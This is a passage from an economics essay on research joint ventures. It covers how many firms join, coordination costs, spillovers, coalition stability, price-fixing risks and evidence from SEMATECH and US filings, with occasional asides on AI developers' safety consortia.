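| 5 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| 10 | 6 / 9 | 5 / 8 | 5 / 8 | 5 / 8 |
| 15 | 8 / 12 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 12 | 6 / 12 |
| 20 | 11 / 16 | 9 / 16 | 9 / 16 | 8 / 16 |
| 30 | 16 / 21 | 14 / 23 | 12 / 23 | 11 / 23 |

With no coordination costs, the equilibrium number of members is always (n + 1)/2 or the next whole number above it, as the formula for a member's sales suggests. The optimum does not always include the whole industry. Falvey and colleagues mention this as a consequence of coordination costs, but in their figures it is also true without such costs in industries of eight or more firms.

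They also conclude that higher coordination costs widen the gap between equilibrium and optimal membership. In large industries the gap grows substantially, from five members to eight with 20 firms and from five to 12 with 30. With ten firms it stays at three, and with five it shrinks from two members to one, because the optimum falls and the equilibrium does not. An industry with a handful of leading developers is closer to these smaller cases, so higher coordination costs give little reason to expect a larger shortfall there, although they do make the venture less useful.

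The general statement that the optimal venture size falls as coordination costs rise also fails for the largest industry, where the optimum rises from 21 members to 23. Working through the formulas suggests why. With 30 firms and free coordination, a venture of 21 does so much research that each of the nine outsiders sells less than 0.2% of what a member sells. Admitting more firms at that point mostly weakens the members' incentive to do research. When δ is 1, the venture has much less of an advantage and an outsider sells nearly as much as a member, so there is more to gain from admitting a few more.

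In *Coordination costs and research joint ventures*, Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak (2013) suggest that the wider gap may strengthen the case for public support when coordination is expensive. However, they also find that a venture can be profitable for its members and still reduce welfare, which limits this argument.

If three of the five firms form a venture and coordination makes their research 5.4 times as expensive as an outsider's, the three laboratories together do exactly as much research as one independent firm. All five firms sell as much as they would have without the venture, and customers pay the same price. The members are still better off, because each spends 40% less on research than it would alone. If coordination costs rise further, the members do less research and the price goes up. Once their research is about 11 times as expensive as an outsider's, total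 surplus is lower than it would be without the venture, though the members' profits are still slightly higher. By then the outsiders earn more than the members, so the venture might not last. Costs this high are far above those in the table, where research by a venture of three is at most three times as expensive as normal.

Leaks have the opposite effect on membership over most of their range. Atallah solved his model for ten firms and varied the fraction of the members' shared results that reaches outsiders. When up to 40% leaks, the venture has six members. It grows to seven at 50%, eight at 70%, and all ten at 80% and 90%. An outsider that already receives most of the venture's results is a strong competitor, so letting it in hurts the members less. Up to 70%, some outsiders want to join but the members turn them away, although total surplus would be highest with eight or nine members.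 If everything leaks, the venture shrinks to two because outsiders don't want to join.

A consortium that protects its findings well may therefore admit fewer companies than one whose findings leak. In Atallah's model, though, as leakage rises, members' profits generally fall and each member does less research, so a consortium with more members would not necessarily be doing more research.

### Unequal companies

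The firms in these models are identical before any of them join, so the models predict how many firms become members but not which ones. If some companies have more to offer than others, members will care about which companies apply as well as how many.

The market from the opening example illustrates this effect. The price is 100 minus total output, and unit cost is 40 before any discovery. Suppose there are three developers. A and B have each made a discovery that cuts unit cost by 6 and have shared them, so both have a unit cost of 28. C's discovery cuts unit cost by only 2, so its unit cost is 38. A and B earn 420 each, and C earns 110. If A and B admit C, all three have a unit cost of 26 and earn 342 each. A and B would each lose 78, even though their own unit costs would fall from 28 to 26.

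If C's discovery had also been worth 6, A and B would have earned 380 each whether or not they admitted C. In this market, they lose by admitting C whenever it brings less than half of what it receives. A weaker company therefore gains most from joining, but members also have the most reason to refuse it.

*Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010) studies three firms with different costs that share technology but set their research budgets separately. Only two outcomes are stable: either the two most efficient firms share with each other and exclude the third, or all three share. Sharing among all three is better for society unless production costs were initially high, in which case sharing between two is better. Both outcomes produce less total research than any other grouping, which fits the earlier finding that members do less research when they share results without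 a joint budget. Atallah reports that Röller and colleagues also found that large firms have an incentive not to form research consortia with small ones.

The strongest company may be the one that stays out. Atallah points out that firms that have fallen behind may form a venture to catch up, and the leader then has no interest in joining.

### Many members or much shared work

Members can limit what they give away by refusing newcomers or by sharing less of their work. Bourreau, Dogan and Manant (2010), in *Size of RJVs and Degree of Cooperation in Product Development*, consider firms that develop some components of a product together and the rest alone, as carmakers do when they share a transmission or a hybrid system. The fraction they develop together is the venture's scope.

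Suppose a product costs 100 to develop and four members develop half of it together. Each pays 50 for the half it develops alone and 12.5 for its share of the joint half, or 62.5 in total. A fifth member would save each of the four another 2.5. If the four instead extended the joint part to three quarters of the product, each would save 18.75, but their products would be more alike and they would compete harder for the same customers. Each new member also tends to increase competition, because one more firm then sells a product built from the same parts.

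Bourreau and colleagues could not solve the full model with algebra, so they simulated millions of cases with different costs and numbers of firms. When the number of members is fixed, larger ventures share fewer components on average. When the number of shared components is fixed, ventures that share more components have fewer members on average. But when the members choose both, larger ventures tend to share more components.

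These results are compatible. When members choose both how many companies to admit and how many components to share, some industry conditions favour more of both. High development costs, for example, increase the savings from each extra member and each extra shared component. But if someone else requires more of one, members cut back on the other to keep their products from becoming too similar. A rule that required a consortium to admit everyone could therefore lead the existing members to share less. For AI developers, this could mean circulating summaries of tests they had run alone instead of testing one another's models.

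In the simulations, when the scope is fixed and there are many firms, a venture in equilibrium may also include either the whole industry or less than about half of it. As a small venture grows, each new member's product takes sales from the others. In a large venture, members cut their output, which supports the price, and this benefit is greater than the loss of sales. A venture can therefore stay small because its members would lose from the next few admissions, even if they would be better off with the whole industry inside.

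Bourreau and colleagues find that the number of members and the scope of the venture can each be too large or too small for society, whereas in most models of cost-cutting research membership always falls short. Customers value variety, and they lose whenever membership or scope increases because lower prices do not make up for products becoming more similar. Outsiders gain because the members sell less while the outsiders' own products remain distinctive. In the five-firm example, by contrast, outsiders lost as the venture grew because only the members' costs fell. When the venture in the simulations includes the whole industry, there are no outsiders left to benefit, and its scope is always wider than would be best for society.

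## When do companies stay out because they benefit anyway?

In the earlier five-firm example, every outsider wanted to join the venture, but the members refused to admit them. A company may also stay out of a venture that would admit it, because it will get enough of the results without joining.

### The stability test

Membership is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Models of this kind go back to 1983 work on price cartels, according to *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser, 2008), a review written for an international programme that shares environmental data.

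As in the single-venture model, a member deciding whether to leave a group of four compares its current profit with what it would earn outside a group of three. The remaining three may do less research because they have one fewer partner to consider, which would leave less for the departing member to benefit from. So the venture may stay together even if outsiders earn more than members.

The test shows whether a group of a given size would last but, as Atallah notes, very little about how the group formed.

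### An illustration without competition

The following model is only an illustration and leaves out competition for customers, so a company loses nothing when another learns something. There are n equal companies, and k of them form a venture. Each unit of knowledge is worth b to any company that has it, and x units of research cost a company cx²/2. Members share all their results with one another, and a fraction β of those results reaches outsiders. The same fraction of each outsider's results reaches every other company.

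An outsider considers only its own benefit, so it does research until another unit would cost as much as it is worth, at x = b/c. Members set a joint budget. Each unit of a member's research is worth b to all k of them, so each member does kb/c. The venture as a whole produces k² units of knowledge, measured in units of b/c. Measuring payoffs in units of b²/c, a member earns M and an outsider earns O:

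$$M(k) = \frac{k^2}{2} + \beta(n-k), \qquad O(k) = \frac{1}{2} + \beta k^2 + \beta(n-k-1).$$

The table shows the outcome for six companies when everything leaks (β = 1).

| Members | Research per member | Total research | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no venture) | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 42 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 57 |
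| 4 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 93 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | none left | 108 |

Existing members would never refuse a newcomer, because each one raises their payoff, but the venture still stops at three members. An outsider earns 11.5 when there are three members and would earn only 10 by joining as the fourth. Each of the three members earns 7.5 and would earn the same if it left the other two. I assume that a company with nothing to gain from leaving stays.

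Three is the limit because a company in any larger group would save more by leaving than it would lose. Leaving the group of six would cut its research bill from 18 to 0.5 and reduce total knowledge from 36 units to 26, so the company would save 17.5 and lose 10. If it left the group of three, it would save 4 and lose 4. The saving grows with the square of the group's size, while the loss grows by only 2 with each extra member.

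For other values of β, a member stays if M(k) is at least O(k − 1). The term β(n − k) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{k^2-1}{2} \ge \beta(k-1)^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k+1 \ge 2\beta(k-1).$$

If β is one half or less, this holds for a group of any size, and all n companies join. If β is above one half, membership is stable up to

$$k = \frac{2\beta+1}{2\beta-1},$$

or up to the whole industry if that is smaller. The limit is three members at β = 1, five at β = 0.75 and eleven at β = 0.6. At β = 1 the third member is exactly indifferent, so any cost of joining, such as capability leakage, would reduce the group to two.

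Keeping results from outsiders can therefore raise the total payoff, even though sharing them would cost nothing. With six companies, the total is 57 when everything leaks (β = 1) and three join. It rises to 85.5 at β = 0.75, when five join, and to 108 at β = 0.7, when all six do. The gain comes entirely from more companies joining. If membership stayed at three, lowering β from 1 to 0.75 would reduce the total from 57 to 46.5. An AI safety consortium that publishes all its test methods may face this trade-off, unless members also learn things that outsiders cannot, for example by working directly with one another's unreleased models.

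At β = 1, the illustration has the same mathematics as a standard model of a treaty to reduce pollution. One country's cut in emissions benefits every country, including those that haven't signed the treaty, and each further cut costs more than the last. The stable group of three is a well-known result in that literature and holds however many countries there are. The group's share of the possible gain from cooperation therefore shrinks as the number of participants grows, from 32% with six participants to 12% with ten and 3% with 20.

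Outsiders to a treaty may also emit more when its members emit less. Heumesser, drawing on work by Carraro and Siniscalco, expects small coalitions in that case, but thinks full cooperation is possible if outsiders enjoy the benefits without emitting more. The illustration suggests that this is too hopeful, because only three companies join when everything leaks, even though outsiders do the same amount of research whatever the members do.

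### Several groups at once

The remaining companies could also form a group of their own. Yi and Hyukseung Shin's 2000 model of research coalitions lets an industry divide into any number of groups. Firms in a group set their research budgets jointly, but they learn no more from one another than from outsiders, because β is the same between any two firms. In the illustration, this is true only when β = 1.

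Yi and Shin compare two rules for forming groups. Under open membership, each firm names the group it wants and joins it. Under exclusive membership, each firm lists the partners it would accept, and a group forms among firms whose lists are identical. Under either rule, a firm can leave its group and work alone.

An example with four companies, using the payoffs from the illustration at β = 1, shows the effect of the rule. Suppose three have formed a group. Each earns 5.5, and the fourth earns 9.5 on its own. A member of the group would like to leave and form a pair with the fourth, because it would then do less research and earn 6. The fourth would want to refuse, because its own payoff would fall from 9.5 to 6. If it has the right to refuse, the group of three survives. If it doesn't, the companies end up in two pairs, total research falls from 10 units to 8, and the total payoff falls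 from 26 to 24.

Refusal has a different effect here than in the single-venture model, where members of a large group kept outsiders out. When spillovers are high, a small group's refusal to admit new members can keep a large group together, because the large group's members have no better alternative. Yi and Shin describe the result as a more concentrated structure. One division of the industry is more concentrated than another if firms can get from the second to the first by moving, one at a time, into groups at least as large as the ones they leave. For example, eleven firms are more concentrated in groups of six and five than in groups of five, five and one.

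With six firms that also compete for customers, and β at 1, Heumesser reports nine divisions that can last under exclusive membership, which is the number of ways to divide six firms into groups of no more than four. The most concentrated of these is a group of four and a group of two. Under open membership, one firm would move from the larger group to the smaller, leaving two groups of three. Open membership tends to even out group sizes.

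In simulations with five to nine firms and β at 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a coalition of the whole industry never lasted under either rule. In this model, members of a small group always earn more than members of a large one, because they benefit from the large group's research and spend less on their own.

Open membership may also produce no stable outcome. Yi and Shin give an example with five firms, in groups of three and two. One of the three leaves to work alone, so there are two pairs and a single firm. A member of one pair then moves to the other pair, which leaves a group of three and two single firms. The single firms then pair up, which restores the original groups of three and two.

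Yi and Shin find that larger groups can last as β rises, whereas in the illustration a higher β makes the venture smaller. The results differ because members in the illustration always share everything, so a higher β only helps outsiders. In Yi and Shin's model, a higher β also increases how much members learn from one another, which makes a joint budget worth more. The illustration's venture can be larger at lower values of β because members learn things that outsiders don't. If members learned no more from each other than outsiders did, the limit would be three members at every value of β.

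### Pooling what companies already know

Open membership works much better in Yi's other model, where firms pool know-how they already have and none of it reaches outsiders. Suppose again that there are four firms and that K, the size of the market minus the initial unit cost, is 100. If the firms form two pairs, each firm earns 416. If one firm then moved to the other pair, each of those three would earn 441, and the firm left alone would earn 361. That firm would then join too, since each of the four would earn 433.

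The same reasoning applies to any division of the industry. A member of the smallest group can always gain by moving to another group, so the only stable outcome under open membership is a single venture that includes every firm. Under exclusive membership, the group of three would keep the fourth firm out, because admitting it would leave each of them 8 worse off.

Yi says investment explains why this result differs from those of models with joint research budgets. When the know-how already exists, a firm saves nothing by staying out, because members don't have to do any research. In Yi and Shin's model, however, a firm that leaves a large group can spend less on research and still benefit from the group's results.

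A firm may still want to join when know-how leaks. Suppose that 90% of each firm's know-how reached firms outside its group. In the four-firm example, the fourth firm would then earn 425 outside the group of three and 433 by joining, so it would still prefer to join. But if the group's know-how leaked and the fourth firm kept its own secret, it would earn 448 outside and would not join. Every outsider also wants to join in the earlier five-firm example, where firms choose how much research to do but none of it leaks. In these examples, companies stay out when they can get most of the members' results anyway and, by not joining, keep either money they would have spent on research or know-how their competitors lack.

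Outsiders can benefit from members' restraint as well as from their knowledge. Yi suggests that if the members of the joint venture he models chose their investments together, they would invest less, because each firm's investment takes sales from the others. Outsiders would gain from this, as they do when a cartel restricts output. In related work on output cartels, Yi finds that a cartel of the whole industry is unstable under open membership if there are three or more firms.

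This suggests that an AI developer would save little effort by staying out of an exchange of tests that companies have already built, though it may lose an advantage by joining. It has more reason to let others pay for research into new tests, especially if it expects them to publish the results.

### How members respond to leaks

In Atallah's model, the members of a venture also decide how much to tell one another, and only the results they share can leak. They can respond to a greater risk of leaks by sharing less, doing less research, or admitting more firms.

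Suppose that each of k members does x units of research. If they share it, each member's unit cost falls by a further (k − 1)x, and each outsider's falls by βkx. When n firms compete over output, this raises the members' sales as long as

$$\beta < \frac{(k-1)(n-k+1)}{k(n-k)}.$$

Members of a joint venture share all their research if the fraction that leaks to outsiders is below a threshold, and none if it is above. Among ten firms, a venture of two shares if less than 56% leaks, and a venture of five shares if less than 96% does. Ventures of six or more share regardless of how much leaks. Larger ventures can tolerate more leakage because each added member contributes research and no longer benefits from the leak as an outsider.

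The next table compares the size of a stable venture among ten firms in the illustration with the sizes given earlier for Atallah's model. The illustration has no competition for customers, whereas in Atallah's model firms compete and members can refuse newcomers.

| Fraction reaching outsiders | 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
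| Atallah | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Competition gives members a reason to refuse newcomers when little of their knowledge leaks out. But if 80% or 90% leaks, competition gives outsiders a reason to join, because even a small gap in knowledge leaves them with higher costs than the members they compete against. Companies that compete closely may therefore be less willing to stay out than the illustration implies.

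If everything leaks, this reason to join disappears and most firms stay outside. The two remaining members are too few to gain from sharing, so they share nothing. Each does less research and earns less than an outsider. A group of six would gain from sharing, but too few firms are willing to join one.

At lower levels of leakage, the firms outside the venture in Atallah's model do more research as more of the venture's results reach them. The results lower their costs, which increases their sales, and a further cut in cost is worth more to a firm that sells more. A company with a large research programme may therefore still gain a lot from a consortium it has not joined.

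### Two ventures instead of one

When an industry-wide venture will not form, a second venture may be a good substitute. In the illustration with six companies and β = 1, a group of three and three separate outsiders have a total payoff of 57. If the three outsiders form their own group, both groups are stable and the total rises to 81, which is still less than the 108 that all six could achieve together.

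Two ventures can even be better than one that includes everyone. Kamien and Zang study ventures whose members share results and set a joint budget. They find that splitting a single venture into several competing ones lowers prices in some circumstances, and that exactly two ventures are then best.

A calculation with six firms, K = 100 and γ = 4 (γ sets the cost of research) suggests why. It assumes that nothing leaks between ventures and that members' laboratories partly duplicate one another, so a venture's cost reduction depends on its total spending, with diminishing returns. A single venture of six lowers unit cost by only 6.5, because research gives none of its members an advantage over a competitor. With two ventures of three, each tries to get ahead of the other, and unit cost falls by 14.0. With three ventures of two, it falls by 11.4. As before, a venture's incentive to do research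 depends on k(n − k + 1), which is largest when the venture contains about half the industry.

The firms would prefer the single venture. Each earns 217 in it but only 135 when there are two, because much of the extra research only offsets the other group's. But customers gain more from having two ventures than the firms lose, so total surplus rises from 5,473 to 5,581.

This advantage depends on laboratories duplicating each other's discoveries. If they never do and their results add up, one venture of six members lowers unit cost by the same amount as two ventures of three, and spends a quarter as much. *Competing R&D joint ventures in Cournot oligopoly with spillovers* (Tesoriere, 2015) likewise finds that the effects of competition between ventures depend on how welfare is measured and whether cooperation brings synergies.

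In Greenlee's model, members of one venture prefer their rivals to stay dispersed rather than form another. In the illustration, by contrast, the first group gains from the second because it can use the second group's results and does not compete with it for customers. The ventures in Greenlee's model improve welfare when spillovers are low, but society would do better to ban them when spillovers are high.

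Public authorities have sometimes preferred a single group. Yi describes three research ventures that were competing to set the American standard for high-definition television. In 1993 they merged into a "Grand Alliance" at the strong urging of the Federal Communications Commission, which argued that combining the best parts of their designs could produce a better system and speed up its introduction. Viewers would also have had little use for three incompatible systems, but incompatibility matters less for research into, say, detecting deception in AI models.

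Companies don't have to divide into separate groups. *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks* (Hsieh, König and Liu, 2025) models firms that choose both their research effort and their individual partners. Partners benefit from each other's research, while competition gives a firm reason to do less when its rivals do more. An agreement like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed fits this model better than a single consortium does, because either company could make a similar agreement with Google without the other having to join.

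## What do past research consortia show about who joins and what follows?

Much of the evidence about who joins research ventures comes from filings under the US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Firms that notify the government of a joint venture get milder antitrust treatment. Courts weigh the venture's benefits against its harms, and a firm that loses a case pays actual rather than triple damages. The government publishes each notice, with the members' names and the general subject of the research. The notices don't list firms that applied and were refused or were invited and declined, so they don't directly show whether a company was kept out or chose to stay out.

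The firms that join are much larger than those that don't. In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010) matched filings from 1985 to 1999 with the accounts of publicly traded companies. Members spent an average of $144 million a year on research, compared with $2.6 million for outsiders in the same industries. Industry leaders often belonged to many ventures at once. Intel was in 20, and Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco were each in more than 70. Atallah's suggestion that a leader has no interest in joining firms that are trying to catch up can't be true of ventures in general, although a list of members doesn't show how much each leader contributed.

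### Partners of similar size

A leader may still be selective about its partners. *Strategic Choice of Partners* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2000) extends Kamien, Muller and Zang's model to two firms with different costs. The firm with lower costs sells more, so it gains more from a further cut in unit cost and does more research. If the firms work separately, the gap between them widens. In a joint venture both get the same cut, so the gap stays the same and the larger firm gives up the chance to extend its lead.

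Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and unit costs are 30 for the larger firm and 50 for the smaller one. Working separately, the larger firm cuts its unit cost by 10 and the smaller one by 2. In a joint venture, both cut their unit costs by 9. Before research costs, the venture lowers the larger firm's profit from 1,296 to 1,089 and raises the smaller firm's from 64 to 169. The smaller firm could offer to pay most of the research bill, but its gain of 105 covers only about half of the larger firm's loss of 207. Unless the venture saves the two firms at least 102 in research costs, no division of the bill will suit both. Customers would benefit from the venture because the price would fall from 56 to 54.

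Röller and colleagues compared pairs of firms drawn from the 445 members of 174 research ventures registered between 1988 and 1994. In 502 of the 20,942 usable pairs, both firms belonged to the same venture. Firms with similar assets were more likely to be in a venture together, even after allowing for their industries, the number of members and the expected change in research spending. The estimate is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

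It is less certain whether large firms were excluding small ones. Firms of similar size may have similar research needs, and a small firm may stay out because it can't afford its share or expects to learn the results anyway. Many of the partners were not rivals. In one venture, aerospace companies worked with ceramics companies on composite materials, and neither could lose market share to the other. The measure of size difference is also awkward, because Röller and colleagues divide the gap in assets by the logarithm of the number of members, so the same two firms count as more alike in a large venture than in a small one.

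They also conclude that a firm already in many ventures is less likely to join another, but that estimate is only a third of its standard error. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky (2021) instead finds, using filings from 1986 to 2001, that firms in more ventures were more likely to join another, though each additional venture made less difference than the last.

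### SEMATECH and research spending

Fourteen leading American semiconductor makers, worried about their shrinking market share, formed a consortium called SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology. The US government contributed $100 million a year. *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, a 1994 working paper by Irwin and Klenow, sets out two hypotheses about what such a consortium does. It may commit members to spend more on research they would otherwise neglect because it spills over to others. Or it may let them spend less by sharing results and no longer duplicating one another's work. A subsidy makes more sense under the first hypothesis, because under the second the members have good reason to pay for the consortium themselves.

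Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used company accounts to compare members of the Sematech consortium with the rest of the American semiconductor industry. According to Röller and colleagues, members' research spending fell relative to other firms', which favours the sharing hypothesis, that members spend less because they duplicate less of each other's research.

SEMATECH could have succeeded even though its members spent less on research. In the earlier two-firm example, sharing results cut research spending sharply, but unit cost fell almost as much. In 1992, the US General Accounting Office judged that SEMATECH showed how a consortium could improve an industry's technology. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* presents Irwin and Klenow's work as a rebuttal, but the two conclusions are compatible because the technology could have improved even if the firms would have paid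 for the work without a subsidy. Another evaluation, described in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), did not try to measure the effect on members' own research budgets or the return to society.

Comparing SEMATECH's members with outsiders is an imperfect way to measure its effect on members' research spending. In Atallah's model, outsiders do more research as more of the venture's results reach them. If that happened with SEMATECH, members' spending would have fallen relative to outsiders' even if it had not fallen in dollars. The members were also leading firms, so their budgets might have changed differently from outsiders' even without a consortium.

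SEMATECH may not have been typical, either. Röller and colleagues find that members' research spending rose by an average of 0.36 percentage points of revenue after the ventures in their sample formed. The increase was greater in ventures with more members and in those between firms of similar size. Electronics was one of the industries where spending rose least, which fits the result for SEMATECH. However, their equation explains only about 4% of the variation in spending.

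In theory, a successful venture can raise or lower its members' spending, depending on whether they set a joint budget or only share results. The public filings don't show which kind of agreement the members had, so a change in spending is hard to interpret without a measure of what the research produced.

### What made Japanese consortia productive

Branstetter and Sakakibara used patents as that measure in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, one of the studies the National Research Council cites. They followed firms that took part in Japanese government-sponsored consortia and counted each firm's patents in the technologies its consortium was working on, before, during and after its participation.

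Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from one another (high potential spillovers). They did somewhat worse when members competed in the same product markets, although this association was weak. They were most effective when they concentrated on basic research. These conditions are close to those under which Katz expected industry-wide agreements to benefit society.

Patents are an imperfect measure because firms don't patent everything they discover. The consortia were also government-sponsored, so their membership may differ from what firms would have chosen on their own. The study is therefore better evidence about which groups work well together than about which groups form. It suggests that AI developers with different strengths would make a more productive consortium than close competitors with similar strengths, but the participation of close competitors may matter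 most.

### How joint research can help firms fix prices

Rivals may get less out of a consortium because they hold back what they know. They may also use it to coordinate prices. Duso and colleagues describe three ways joint research could make this coordination easier. A shared asset, such as a laboratory, gives members something to lose if one of them undercuts the rest. Shared technology makes their costs more alike, so they can more easily agree on a price and keep to it. Cooperation on research can also signal a willingness to cooperate on other things.

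It is hard to tell from real ventures whether joint research causes price fixing, because firms choose whether to join, and those that join may already have the most to gain from fixing prices. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher can set costs, demand and spillovers, and compare prices with and without joint research. Duso and colleagues report that Suetens ran such an experiment, published in 2008, and found that cooperation on research makes price collusion easier. The result supports a causal link, but laboratory participants don't face fines or prison for fixing prices, and the finding concerns prices, not who would join a consortium.

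### A test based on market shares

Duso and colleagues looked for collusion among real firms without needing data on prices or costs. If a research venture only lowers its members' costs, they produce more and take sales from outsiders. If it only helps them collude, they cut output to raise the price, and outsiders expand to replace part of that output. A fall in the members' market share therefore suggests that collusion has outweighed any savings.

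The next table illustrates the test with four equal firms, two of which form a venture. The price is 100 minus total output, and each firm's unit cost is 40. Joint research lowers the members' unit cost to 35. When the two members collude, they choose their output as if they were one firm. Profits exclude the cost of research.

| | Members' share of sales | Price | Profit per member |
|---|---|---|---|
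| No venture | 50% | 52 | 144 |
| Joint research only | 60% | 50 | 225 |
| Collusion only | 33% | 55 | 113 |
| Joint research and collusion | 41% | 53.75 | 176 |

In the last row, the members' lower market share shows that customers pay more than they did without a venture, even though the members' costs have fallen.

One difficulty is that the members in the table earn less when they collude than when they don't, because the outsiders expand so much. When firms compete over quantities, collusion is profitable only if most of the industry takes part. When they compete on price, a smaller group can gain, since outsiders respond by raising their own prices. Duso and colleagues accept that a group of colluding firms has to be large enough to profit, which is one reason they measure how many competitors each firm meets.

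Duso and colleagues counted the competitors that each firm met across all of its ventures, and called the fraction it met its horizontal network. In 1999, for example, Chevron met nine of its 31 competitors, but no single venture included more than five of them. The researchers then estimated how market shares changed over three years, controlling for each firm's previous share and its research spending.

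| Type of participation | Change in market share (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ventures without competitors | +3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ventures with at least one competitor | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Small horizontal network | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Medium horizontal network | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Large horizontal network | −2.8 | 1.4 |

On average, ventures between competitors made no clear difference to market shares, but the quarter of firms with the largest networks lost share. These firms met an average of 39% of their competitors in ventures. Duso and colleagues estimate that collusion starts to outweigh savings once a firm meets more than 18% of its competitors. Of the 678 firms that had joined a venture with a competitor, 198 passed that level at some point. The evidence that ventures between non-competitors raise market shares is weaker than Duso and colleagues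 suggest. They call the estimate significant at the 5% level, but it is only 1.7 times its standard error, and the usual two-sided test requires about two.

The 18% threshold would be a poor guide for an industry with few firms. The median industry in the data had 34 firms. In an industry of five, a company that met just one competitor would already have met 25% of its competitors. The industry categories are also broader than the markets that antitrust authorities examine, so some firms counted as competitors may not have competed with each other.

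Members of large networks might also lose market share because large groups are hard to run. Duso and colleagues checked this by looking at networks of firms that don't compete with each other. Medium and large networks of this kind were associated with higher market shares, so the difficulty of running large groups is an unlikely explanation. But rivals that set a joint research budget also have a reason to do less research when spillovers are low, and could lose share to outsiders without any agreement on prices. Firms that don't compete have no such reason, so the check would not detect this effect. The estimates control for each firm's total research spending, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Customers would be worse off whether rivals agreed on prices or cut research.

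### A change in the amnesty rules

Sovinsky asks whether firms became less keen on research ventures when price-fixing became riskier. In 1993, the US Department of Justice made its amnesty for firms that confess to price-fixing much more generous. The first firm to confess now received amnesty automatically if no investigation had begun, and could still receive it if one had. The amnesty also protected the firm's staff from prosecution. In 1994, the department extended a similar offer to individuals who came forward on their own. Amnesty applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

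The new rules gave each cartel member more reason to fear that another would confess first. They did not change the value of joint research, so if firms joined ventures only for the research, the rules should not have affected whether they joined.

Sovinsky estimated how likely a firm was to join each venture open to it, in three industries with a history of antitrust cases. After the rules changed, this probability fell by an average of 41% for computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% for telecommunications firms and 33% for oil refiners. The drops were small in absolute terms. In computer and electronics manufacturing, for example, the probability of joining any one venture was about 1%, and the new rules lowered it by about 0.3 percentage points.

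In the computer industry, makers of memory chips and microprocessors had the largest drops, between 57% and 90%. Several memory producers were later caught fixing prices. Micron, a member of SEMATECH, sought amnesty, while Samsung, Hynix, Elpida and Infineon pleaded guilty and paid more than $732 million in fines. According to Sovinsky, these companies had been in various research ventures, including SEMATECH. The case shows that firms in research ventures can also fix prices, but it doesn't show that they used a research venture to do it.

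Several checks support Sovinsky's interpretation. The new rules had no significant effect on firms' research spending or patents. When she deliberately used the wrong year for the change, the drop disappeared except in the broadest telecommunications category, where it was about 2%. Congress also extended legal protection to joint production ventures in 1993, which should have increased filings.

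The size of the effect is much less certain. The industry averages seem to include only the statistically significant estimates, which probably makes them too high. When Sovinsky pooled firms from all industries, the drop was only 1.5% to 4%, and it became a small increase under another measure of the members' market power. Everyone faced the new rules at the same time, and her model allows for differences between years, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from other events that could have contributed, such as the internet boom or the changes in telecommunications.

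This problem affects her comparison between ventures less. In most of the markets she studied, the drop was larger for ventures whose members held a larger share of their industry, where collusion would have been most valuable. The exception was long-distance telephone companies, which joined fewer ventures after the change but still favoured those with the most market power.

If Sovinsky is right, some firms had been joining partly to make price fixing easier, and they left or stayed out when price fixing became too risky. In that case, membership fell for a reason that was good for customers. The models in which more members are better assume that firms in a venture keep competing for customers as hard as before.

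### When a larger venture is worse

Suppose five companies each have a unit cost of 40 and a discovery that cuts that cost by 2. The price is again 100 minus total output. Members of a venture can use one another's discoveries, and nothing leaks to outsiders.

| | Price | Combined profits | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No venture | 48.3 | 534 | 1,869 |
| Three members, who compete | 46.3 | 595 | 2,035 |
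| Five members, who compete | 41.7 | 681 | 2,382 |
| Five members, who collude | 65.0 | 1,225 | 1,838 |

The venture should include all five companies if they keep competing. But if including all five leads them to collude completely, society would be better off with three members, or even with no venture. The companies would earn the most by colluding, so their support for a larger venture doesn't show that it would benefit society.

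Including everyone would still produce more total surplus than having three members unless coordination raised the price from 41.7 to above about 58.8. Customers, however, would be worse off once the price passed 46.3. A consortium that tested unreleased AI models might give its members similar chances to coordinate, for example if they learned when rivals planned to launch and how good the new models were.

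In 1985, the US Department of Justice said that joint research would rarely harm competition unless a venture was "overinclusive" and left too few firms outside to do competing research. Röller and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a venture of large firms can exclude smaller ones and increase its members' market power. They find that customers don't necessarily lose even then, because a large firm working alone may do enough extra research to lower the price.

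### Why nobody has measured the best size

None of these studies estimates the welfare optimum. The 18% threshold comes closest, but it is the point where a network starts to harm customers. It leaves out members' profits and effects on third parties, and it applies to one firm's contacts across several ventures, not the size of a single venture.

To find the optimal membership, researchers would have to estimate what firms would have spent, charged and earned if different firms had joined. Sovinsky explains that she did not attempt this because it would have required a model of how firms choose research, partners and prices over time, a way to decide between several possible outcomes, and data on costs, which companies often keep secret.

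The companies most likely to be refused membership are also the most likely to be missing from the data. Duso and colleagues began with 5,755 companies named in filings and could match only 1,013 to financial records. Most of the unmatched companies were small. Ventures made up entirely of small firms may never have filed, since they had little reason to fear an antitrust case. None of the studies has data on rejected applications or declined invitations.

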